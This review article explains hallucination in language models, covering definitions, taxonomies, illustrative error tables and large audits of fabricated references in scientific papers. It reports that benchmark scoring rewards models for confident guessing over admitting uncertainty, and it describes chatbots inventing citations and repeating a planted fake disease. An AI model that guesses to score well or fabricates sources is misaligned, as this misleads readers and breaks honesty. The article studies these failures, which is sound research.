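# Invented references, faulty reasoning and domain-transfer errors in language models: cases from dialogue, question answering and long-document summarisation

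## What hallucination means and how its kinds are sorted

In research on language models, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Examples include a chatbot citing a nonexistent court case and a summariser reporting a company's loss as a profit. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the term to computer vision, where it first referred to something useful, such as filling in missing parts of an image. Image captioning researchers later used it for objects that a program mentioned but that were not in the image, and researchers working on text adopted it for unsupported sentences.

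Researchers still do not agree on what hallucination covers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The disagreements are easier to follow once we know roughly how a model produces a sentence.

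### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. After the opening "The first Ebola vaccine won approval in", a model might assign a probability of 60 per cent to "2019", 15 per cent to "2015" and small amounts to thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented, and each year is treated as one token for simplicity). A decoding step then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A one-page answer takes several hundred rounds.

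Nothing in this loop checks the sentence against the world. If "2015" comes up, the model computes the rest of the answer from it, and the mistake can grow like a snowball, a comparison also used in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The survey adds that the decoding step matters too. Developers usually add some randomness to this step because always taking the likeliest continuation gives surprisingly poor prose. A higher "temperature" setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often, which also increases hallucination.

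The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Grammar, facts and popular misconceptions all end up in the same parameters. Facts that appear often in the text tend to affect the parameters strongly, while rare ones affect them weakly or not at all. The resulting model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

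Later training, called post-training, turns the language model into an assistant. Huang and colleagues describe the two classic steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model to favour responses that the second model scores highly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training techniques, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces output. Much of that extra computing goes into a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

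Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it does not know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns zero, so a model tuned to do well on such tests will guess.

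In retrieval, a program searches the web or a database before the model answers and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the next-token probabilities depend on those pages as well as on the parameters. This helps a great deal when a document states the answer. It helps much less when the answer has to be inferred, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. The model can also still misread or override the retrieved page. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, which the question places on the east coast above New York. The retrieved page identifies Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no capital, but the model still answers "Freedstadt".

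### The two standard divisions

Ji and colleagues classify hallucinations in tasks that come with a source text by how the output relates to that source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of their news-summary examples, the article dates the American approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, so a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. In another, the article reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started but gives no location. A summary stating that China has started them contains an extrinsic hallucination, though the statement might well be true. Ji and colleagues found very low tolerance for additions in summarising and rather more in open-ended chat, where a reply should also be engaging.

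This scheme is awkward for chatbots because most questions come with no source text. Huang and colleagues therefore sort hallucinations by what the output is checked against. A factuality hallucination disagrees with the real world, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness hallucination disagrees with the text the model was given, as when that text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary places it in "mountain ranges". Huang and colleagues also count ignoring the user's instruction and self-contradiction as unfaithful.

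The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one standard but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call that a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would accept it as true.

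Their proposed cure is to make every test state its assumptions. The designer names a reference world *W* (what counts as true), a view *V* (how much of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy *P* (which source wins when two disagree). A truth function *T* then labels each atomic claim, meaning each separately checkable statement in the output, as true, false or unknown. An output *y* to an input *x* hallucinates exactly when at least one claim *c* among its claims *C(y)* comes out false:

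∃ *c* ∈ *C(y)* such that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false, given *W* and *P*.

The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if *W* is the passage, but not if *W* is the real world. Having to specify *W* is useful, though the definition is less unifying than the paper's title suggests. If the article is the reference world, the invented Chinese trials would be classed as "unknown", and the definition does not count unknown claims as hallucinations. It therefore excludes a large part of Ji and colleagues' extrinsic class unless the designer adds a rule that unsupported claims are false.

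### Finer classes

Other researchers have tried to sort hallucinations into narrower classes. *Cognitive Mirage* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, went task by task and found a different set of labels for nearly every task. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) keeps both standard divisions and adds a long list beneath them. The list includes temporal disorientation (such as a claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize), ethical violations such as defamation, "amalgamated" answers that wrongly combine several facts, nonsense, and separate entries for dialogue, summarising, question answering, code and images.

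This list sorts errors by several principles at once. Temporal errors are defined by their content, ethical violations by the harm they do, and the task entries by their setting. An invented court case appears twice, under fabricated entities and under legal inaccuracies, which Cossio files as an ethical violation. This overlap makes the taxonomy a decent checklist of what can go wrong but a poor basis for counting errors.

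*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy designed for counting hallucinations. It has three levels, with faithfulness and factuality at the top, five groups in the middle and 11 classes at the bottom. The faithfulness classes are wrong task, unmet requirements, contradiction of the input, baseless additions, omissions, self-contradiction and incoherent structure. The factuality classes are errors of recall, errors of inference, fabricated entities and fictional attributions. A fabricated entity, such as a paper nobody wrote, does not exist, whereas a fictional attribution assigns an invented claim or quotation to something real.

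Even with written definitions, the classes are hard to apply. Xu and colleagues had two annotators check whether each test item fitted its assigned class, and the annotators agreed 80.56 per cent of the time. Their best detection model distinguished hallucinated outputs from clean ones with 89.10 per cent accuracy and identified the exact class with 83.05 per cent. It did worst on the two kinds of factual mistake, recall and inference, which it often labelled clean. This is to be expected, since a wrong date, unlike a contradiction within the text, cannot be detected from the text alone.

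### Three error types in three tasks

Three kinds of failure cut across all these schemes. A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper, case or page that does not exist. It is one type of reference failure, a group that also includes citations to real sources with wrong details. In a related problem, the content-grounding failure, the source is real but does not contain what the model cites it for. Faulty reasoning is a chain of steps in which one step does not follow from the earlier ones, or the answer contradicts the steps. A domain-transfer error comes from domain shift, a difference between a model's training material and the material it is used on. Huang and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that models learn mostly from general text, so they are weaker in specialised fields such as medicine and law and often fill the gap with fabrications.

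The three types overlap because domain-transfer errors are defined by their cause, while invented references and faulty reasoning are defined by what is wrong with the output. If a model invents a legal precedent because it was trained on little case law, the error is both an invented reference and a domain-transfer error.

The tasks differ mainly in what information the model has. In dialogue, each reply builds on the earlier turns, including any mistakes in them. In open-domain question answering, the question can concern anything and comes with no document, so the model answers from its parameters or from retrieved text. In long-document summarisation, the model is given the source, but it runs to many pages. In the table below, two cells hold published examples and the other seven hold invented ones.

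| | Dialogue | Open-domain question answering | Long-document summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated reference** | A tenant asks for a precedent to quote to a landlord. The chatbot supplies a case name, year and page number for a case that never took place. | Asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, three chatbots gave three different titles, none of them real (Kalai and colleagues). | The summary of a 60-page medical review credits a finding to "Harlow 2019", a paper that is neither in the review nor anywhere else. |
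| **Faulty reasoning** | A chatbot works out that a train leaving at 14:10 and taking 95 minutes arrives at 15:45. One turn later it tells the user that the 15:30 connection will be fine. | Asked whether Mozart or Schubert died younger, a model correctly gives their ages as 35 and 31, then answers "Mozart". | An annual report shows sales of 40 million followed by 30 million. The summary quotes both figures and concludes that sales rose. |
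| **Domain-transfer error** | A chatbot built for hotel bookings moves to a hospital helpline and commiserates with a patient over a "negative" biopsy. | A general-purpose model blames the metabolic disease phenylketonuria on the haemoglobin gene; the fault lies in the PAH gene (Huang and colleagues). | A summariser built on news stories, which open with the main point, takes the losing side's opening argument in a judgment for the ruling. |

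### Whether faulty reasoning counts

Researchers disagree about whether the middle row of the table counts as hallucination. Huang and colleagues include it, giving the example of a model that solves 2*x* + 3 = 11 by correctly reaching 2*x* = 8, then divides by 2 and gives *x* = 3. They classify this "logical inconsistency" as a faithfulness error because they hold that an answer should be consistent with itself as well as with its input.

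Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, a test built on conversations in which models must cite their sources, define a hallucination as output that neither the model's training nor the documents in its input support. They exclude faulty reasoning, so a model that writes 1 + 1 = 3 has reasoned badly but has not hallucinated. They also exclude failed searches and outdated training data. Liu and colleagues draw a similar line for agents, which are programs that act on web pages and in similar settings. An agent that reports clicking a button that is not on the page has hallucinated, whereas one that reads the page correctly but picks a poor action has made a planning error.

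The narrow definition makes a hallucination rate easier to interpret because it covers only one kind of error. If a model's rate falls after its developers add web search, the likely reason is that it now has sources for claims it used to make up. Web search doesn't correct a mistake in division, so counting both kinds of error would obscure the improvement. The broad definition covers more of the errors that mislead readers. Someone who reads a confident, well-written wrong answer is misled whether the model lacked a fact or mishandled one, and usually cannot tell which happened. A checker can also find self-contradictions without consulting any outside source, which makes them practical to include.

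The narrow definition is hard to maintain in practice. If a model cites two real studies and draws a conclusion that neither supports, the cause is bad inference. But a checker that compares the conclusion with the cited pages will find no support and record the reasoning error as a content-grounding failure. No one can determine what a model's parameters "support" by inspecting them, either. Fan and colleagues concede that this criterion is difficult to apply, which is one reason they require citations.

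Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether the model expressed any doubt and whether the error persists when the question is reworded. They ask the same question in about ten paraphrases that add no hints. If any version gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation". If none does but the model admits uncertainty at least once, they do not call it a hallucination. The slip over *x* = 3 would probably count as a semantic illusion, since a second attempt at such an easy equation should give 4. The labels depend on how many paraphrases are tried, because an extra one can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse. Even so, they help predict how well correction will work. Across the 14 methods that Kim and colleagues re-evaluated, those meant to correct errors worked far better on illusions than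 on confabulations.

Some of this dispute comes from habit more than principle. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination. Of these, 23 said that researchers should separate confident error from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own paper had done so. The broad definition does little harm as long as researchers count invented sources and bad arithmetic separately.

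### Repeating a false source

Another distinction is between making something up and repeating what someone else made up. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and planted it in blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The preprints contained clear signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section includes an admission that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

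Chatbots offered the condition as a diagnosis anyway. When a user described pink, irritated eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies, then bixonimania once the user had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed article then cited the condition as an emerging diagnosis, which gave the chatbots a more respectable source. The journal retracted the article in March 2026.

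Whether the chatbots hallucinated depends on the definition. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) would say they did not, because *HalluLens* reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. It classes a false statement that any part of the training data supports as a failure of factuality. Likewise, a model whose training data end in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating, because it reports its data correctly. Huang and colleagues measure against the real world, so they would say the chatbots did hallucinate. They call it an "imitative falsehood" when a model repeats an error common in its training text.

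Bang and colleagues' definition is more useful in practice, because repeating a false source and inventing a fact need different remedies. Retrieval is the standard remedy for invented facts, but here it could make things worse by fetching the preprint. A citation check would not catch the error either, because the preprint existed and did describe the disease. Judging whether the source was credible would have helped. A chatbot could easily move from repeating a false source to hallucinating, however. If it had also recommended eye drops for bixonimania that none of the planted texts mentioned, that addition would be a hallucination by either definition.

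Their rule also requires knowing what a model was trained on, which outsiders rarely know. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for well-known sets of short factual questions, nobody has generally established that the training data contain all the answers, so a wrong reply could belong to either category.

### Rates per claim and per response

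Much of the confusion over published hallucination rates comes from the denominator, which can be the number of claims or the number of responses. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions. Five answers are short, with two claims each, all supported. The other five are long, with 18 claims each, exactly one of which is unsupported. Five of the 100 claims are unsupported, so the rate per claim is 5 per cent. Five of the ten answers contain an unsupported claim, so the rate per response is 50 per cent. If all five unsupported claims were in a single long answer, the rate per claim would still be 5 per cent, but the rate per response would fall to 10 per cent.

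Abstentions also change the rate. If the chatbot declined ten further questions and the evaluator counts those refusals as responses, the rate falls from 50 per cent to 25. Some tests of short factual questions instead divide by the number of answers that were not correct.

Most of the gap comes from length. If each claim has an independent chance *p* of being unsupported, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At *p* = 0.05, that is about 10 per cent for two claims and 60 per cent for 18. Real errors are not independent, since one often leads to the next, but a rate per response still penalises long answers. A rate per claim can favour them, because a model can lower it by padding its answers with safe, true statements.

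Researchers count hallucinations either per response or per claim. Under the definition from Liu and colleagues, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains a single false claim. Fan and colleagues count individual claims in law, research and medicine but judge each programming answer as a whole, so their programming figures are not directly comparable with those for the other three fields.

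A rate per claim also depends on who splits the output into claims. This is often a judge model, a second language model that decides whether the evidence supports the first one's output. Liu and colleagues give the example of an article about a company that missed its revenue forecast because of supply-chain trouble. In the model's two-sentence summary, the company beats the forecast and its chief executive praises a strong performance "despite supply chain challenges". They extract three claims from the summary and find two of them false, a rate of 67 per cent. A splitter that also extracted the supply-chain trouble, which the article does report, would find two false claims out of four, a rate of 50 per cent.

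## References to papers that do not exist in the scientific literature

Scientific papers are a good place to count hallucinations, because nearly every paper ends with a list of sources and anyone can look up whether a source exists. But a year's papers contain many millions of references, too many to check by hand, and even a careful automatic check fails to find some real ones. Two audits published in May 2026 dealt with this problem differently, and the rates of fabricated references they reported differ by a factor of about 65.

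### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four online archives. arXiv holds preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv holds preprints in biology, and SSRN holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds the full text of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and the team sampled a random tenth of its recent papers.

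The researchers looked only for fabricated references whose titles do not exist. Their program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly works. This matched 95.1 per cent of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33 per cent unmatched. Re-extracting titles that the program had garbled reduced this to 1.54 per cent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found either a clear match or several papers citing the same title. Accepting titles because several papers cite them is lenient, since a fabricated reference that several authors have copied would pass as real.

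A real reference can fail all these steps because it is oddly formatted or comes from a small journal that no database covers. The share of unmatched references stayed roughly level until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and rose sharply from 2023. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess over it as hallucinated.

Suppose a hypothetical baseline in which 500 of every 100,000 references (0.5 per cent) were unmatched in 2021. If 890 of every 100,000 are unmatched in August 2025, the excess is 390, or 0.39 per cent. Calling all 890 hallucinated would more than double the estimate. The subtraction gives only a total and does not show which 390 of the 890 are fabricated.

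Without a baseline, errors in reading references can be mistaken for fabricated citations. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. In November İlter (2026) withdrew the figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces broke real identifiers and fragments of tables looked like citations. Using the surveys' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent. None of the 939 citations originally classed as "phantom" matched any of these 13.

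Zhao and colleagues also had to extract many references from PDFs, including those of about 39 per cent of the arXiv papers. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of extraction errors that occur at a steady rate, but not of errors that become more common over time. For example, if researchers now cite more new preprints that the databases have yet to index, some of those citations will be counted as hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues report that their estimates held up under several alternative checks.

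### How common they are and where they appear

These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Archive | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives received 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, so more of these references appear in peer-reviewed journals than in preprints. İlter's 0.14 per cent is lower than the arXiv figure, but it is based on only 50 papers, two of which contained 11 of the 13 fakes.

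In the much larger sample, the invented references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. The share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10 per cent) rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN the figures were 7.4 and 2.0 points. A few careless or dishonest authors therefore cannot explain most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think it more likely that authors ask a model for references, receive a mixture of real and invented ones, and paste some in without checking.

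Inexperienced authors cite nonexistent papers more often. The researchers counted the publications up to 2022 of each paper's last author, who in many fields is the senior one. On arXiv, the last authors of papers with hallucinated references had published 62.1 per cent less than those of comparable papers. The gap was 73.2 per cent on SSRN and 27.4 per cent in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than large teams.

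When hallucinated references credit real researchers, they mostly credit established ones. Authors named in hallucinated references are 22.2 per cent less likely to match any real researcher than authors named in ordinary references. Those who do match one have on average 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than authors named in comparable real references, and are somewhat more likely to have a male name. The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors. If the models suggested many of those too, the distortion of credit extends well beyond the hallucinated references.

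Existing checks stop only some non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found a hallucination rate of 2.2 per cent by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany fake references. An estimated 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv still got through.

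Journals also missed most of the hallucinated references in the papers they published. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there. However, this sample excludes preprints that journals rejected. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) interviewed an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. A company that screens manuscripts for publishers told them that it flags about ten times as many suspicious citations in submissions as in published papers. Journals may well be rejecting many of the worst manuscripts but leaving fake references in those they accept.

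### Why a second audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. They examined 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles, which doctors and guideline writers rely on, had a rate 57 per cent higher than other papers.

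CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the team's stricter method. A program looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. If a mismatch remained after several filters, the program searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed but the identifier was wrong.

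Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fake references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27 per cent, or one in 370. Their estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

The gap is partly due to dates, because the lower figure is an average that includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly one reference in 7,700 was fabricated. For similar dates, the two audits still differ by a factor of about 20.

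Most of the rest probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues did not check. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only those with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives each article it lists. PubMed cannot assign a number to an article that does not exist, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if somebody, or some publisher's software, had attached another article's number to it. Most of the fakes are therefore probably among the 28.5 million references without a number.

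A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Of 1,000 references from late 2025, 2.7 would be hallucinated at Zhao and colleagues' rate. About 773 would have a PubMed identifier, and 0.1 of those would be fabricated at Topaz and colleagues' rate. The other 2.6 would have to be among the 227 without an identifier, a rate of about 1.1 per cent. That is lower than the rate on SSRN, so it is quite believable.

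The two methods also err in opposite directions. Topaz and colleagues checked how many of the references they flagged were fabricated (91 per cent), but not how many fabricated references they missed. Zhao and colleagues do not confirm that any individual reference is fake, and their excess may include real works that the databases lack.

An independent count supports the higher estimate. Naddaf and Quill report that Nature's news team and the screening company Grounded AI randomly sampled about 4,000 publications from 2025 and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists checked the top 100 by hand and confirmed that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6 per cent of the sample, or some 110,000 publications if that rate holds for the whole year's literature. Further checking would probably have found more. Topaz and colleagues' figure for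 the same year is 0.2 per cent. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, the proportion of papers with a small share of unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, close to the Nature result. The Lancet audit is good evidence that fabricated references are increasing quickly, but its total is almost certainly much too low.

### What the fakes look like

At conferences, checkers have collected enough individual fakes to sort them. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and published 100 apparently hallucinated citations from 53 of them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified each by its most obvious fault:

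| Main fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | A journal article on "avatar-based interaction" by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | Nine people who did write a paper together in 2020, with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Working identifier that leads to another paper | 4 | A paper on "few-shot learning" whose arXiv number opens an article by different authors |
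| Unfilled template | 2 | An author named "Firstname Lastname", with a link "to be updated" |
| Plausible but non-existent title | 1 | A 2023 work on "induction heads in GPT-2" by "Nanda, N." |

Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these 53 papers. Most contained only one or two bad citations, but one paper, on measuring the uncertainty of language models, had 13.

Ansari, working alone, gave every citation a secondary fault as well as a main one. The finding that all 100 citations combined several faults, which Ansari emphasises, therefore follows from the procedure. The secondary labels are still informative. Including them raises the number of citations with a working identifier for an unrelated paper to 33, so a reviewer who clicked the link and saw a real article would often have been reassured.

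The mixed group also contains some real papers. One citation is to MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but it omits two authors, adds someone who was not an author and names the wrong conference. This is a reference failure but not a fabricated reference, and Zhao and colleagues' title search would have passed it.

Ansari concludes that models usually invent references from scratch. However, nine of İlter's 13 cases were "chimeric", meaning that they combined parts of a real publication with invented ones. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, under its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter traced the parts of doubtful references by hand, and a less thorough search might have classified some of these as entirely invented. With 100 citations in Ansari's set and 13 in İlter's, the proportion of each type is still unknown.

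For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) collected all 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, from three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, and extracted about 740,000 citations. Their program looked for citations of arXiv preprints or papers from these conferences and flagged any whose title had no close match in the databases. The team then checked by hand and confirmed that 295 papers contained at least one fake citation, only 20 of them from 2024. At EMNLP in November 2025, the last conference in the set, 3.7 per cent of papers contained at least one.

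One example names three authors, a respected journal and a plausible title about conversational agents for language learning, but its link opens a paper on an unrelated model called Canine. Another lists a preprint as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", which would be odd in a finished bibliography.

Papers with more flagged citations were more likely to contain a fake one. When the program flagged a single citation, the paper contained a fake only 5 per cent of the time, since most flags came from scanning errors. This rose to 61 per cent with four flags and 100 per cent with nine or more. But two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so a screener who checked only the papers with the most flags would miss most of them.

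Conference organisers have since started checking citations themselves. For the 2026 edition of ICLR, another large AI conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and passed 9,000 to human reviewers, according to Naddaf and Quill. About 1,000 manuscripts had flagged citations. The organisers rejected those with confirmed hallucinations but did not disclose how many there were. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that a check of the final versions of accepted papers at ACL 2026 found more than 100 that cited works that do not exist.

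### Whether a missing reference proves that AI was used

The obvious inference from a non-existent reference is that a chatbot made it up, but there are other possible explanations.

A reference that looks fabricated most commonly points to a work that does exist. In İlter's second audit, 326 of the 9,281 references needed a closer look, and only 13 of those were fabricated. Of the 100 most suspicious publications in the Nature analysis, 22 had references that turned out to be genuine. Another 13 could not be decided, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

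Indexing gaps cannot explain the increase, however. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) applied the same procedure to the same four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025 and checked every flagged reference by hand. They found no untraceable citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. The conferences did not start citing obscure sources between those years, so indexing gaps would have produced untraceable citations in 2021 as well.

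Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or places on an author list, are another possible source of invented references. Topaz and colleagues found traces of them, including two people who were core co-authors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references across those papers. This explanation is compatible with the AI one, since mills can use chatbots too. Mills also seem an unlikely main source at NeurIPS, where Ansari found affected papers from MIT, Cambridge and Google. Dishonest authors have always been able to invent references by hand, so it would be strange if many more had started doing so from 2023 onwards without some new tool that made it easy.

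The steep rise in invented references from mid-2024 fits AI use, but publication delays alone may not explain when it began. Topaz and colleagues attribute the timing to these delays, since chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days to appear. Zhao and colleagues, however, see the same rise in preprints, which have no such delay. They suggest that it followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which gather citations automatically. They also found that hallucinated references are more common in the arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in the individual papers with the strongest signs.

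Authors rarely confirm that a fabricated reference came from a language model. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose AI use, but none disclosed using it for citations. One exception began when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dentistry journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference placed it in Nature and gave an identifier that did not lead to it. One of the dentistry paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference had come from a language model's suggestion and had slipped in during drafting.

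So AI very probably caused most of the increase, but one fake reference does not show that the author used AI, because the author may have copied it from somewhere else. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which researchers have cited. Bienz and colleagues found one otherwise untraceable title on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. Somebody had posted an unfinished text with empty figures under that title on the day the citing paper was due.

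Ansari found an invented computer vision reference at NeurIPS that had already appeared in an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the fake reference from its training data, but a person or a search tool could equally have copied it from the preprint. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar entries for works known only through citations in other papers have multiplied since 2024 in all four archives. This makes it harder to use Google Scholar to identify fake references.

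### Penalties

Researchers disagree about how severely to treat authors whose papers contain fabricated references. In a commentary on the Lancet audit, two former editors of leading medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) includes a milder view from Topaz, who would retract a paper when the fakes are central to its conclusions and correct it when one or two are incidental. His example of a clear case for retraction was a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared fabricated. Sakai and colleagues oppose punishing authors after acceptance, because the error may have come from a database. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 per cent of the affected papers.

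Topaz's distinction seems the most sensible. A fake reference in a background paragraph is careless and does not affect the experiment, but a review article's references are its evidence, so inventing them comes close to inventing data.

arXiv has taken a harder line. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on the social network X that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples include hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's paper before arXiv will take it, as Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains. Moderators flag a case, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal, according to a summary on daily.dev.

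arXiv's code of conduct makes each author responsible for everything in a paper, however it was produced, so the rule does not depend on proving which tool wrote what. But a fake reference copied from Google Scholar looks the same as one from a chatbot, and "incontrovertible" is a hard standard to meet when a paper has only one bad reference, as is typical.

Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty. Experts in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that the archive received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. The same piece announces a limit on how often anyone may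 submit, which took effect on 1 October. The limit has not reduced the total so far, as arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### What reference checkers can catch

At that volume, screening has to be largely automatic. Badalova and Mayr tested five free reference checkers on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Seventy-one of the references were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong authors or identifiers to works nobody could find.

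| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

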